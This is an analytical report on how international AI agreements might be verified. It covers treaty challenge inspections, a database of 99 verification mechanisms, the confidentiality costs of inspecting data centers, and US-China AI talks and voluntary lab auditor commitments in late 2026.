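Many treaties also provide for challenge inspections, but states rarely use them. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, no member formally requested one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states have not invoked such rights against violators backed by a great power. The right to inspect adds little to the probability of detection if no state is willing to make the accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns of computing should automatically trigger an inspection of a data center.

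Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their wider analysis on an Uppsala University database that covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other directly in 95% of cases. In treaties with more than two members, an international body did the inspecting in 47% of cases. These bodies used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other did.

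The database also contains ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national means of surveillance, and seven that forbid concealment from them. All 17 are in treaties between two states. Inspectors looking for undeclared data centers under a treaty with more parties would benefit from the same protections, but this sample contains no precedent for them in such a treaty.

In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analyse the same 99 mechanisms, though they count 31 agreements. They find 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections. International bodies carry out nine of these, although they run only 21% of all mechanisms. This may mean that states are readier to accept an accusation from a neutral body, but 13 cases is a small sample. The database records only what treaties provide for, so it can't show how often anyone used these rights or whether they deterred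 violations.

AI inspections may reveal more than missile inspections did. Daley cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also expose military weaknesses. An inspector who examined a data center's workloads might learn how a company trains its models or which sites do military work. Better analysis makes this problem worse, since an inspector could combine harmless-looking records with power data and satellite images to work out a rival's plans. Fearing this, a state might offer less access, and its rival, now less sure of compliance, might demand more.

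### Where governments stood in late 2026

On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, and neither quoted passage mentions inspections.

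When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to observe how a military makes decisions.

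The two governments are still competing. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

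In the United States, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the White House that each would hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

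These auditors will differ from treaty inspectors because each company will hire its own, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise risks little beyond its reputation and its relations with the government. The audits might still help a later agreement by giving outsiders experience examining AI developers, but they don't let China gather its own evidence about what American companies are doing. As of early December 2026, no announced agreement appears to let foreign inspectors into either country's data centers.
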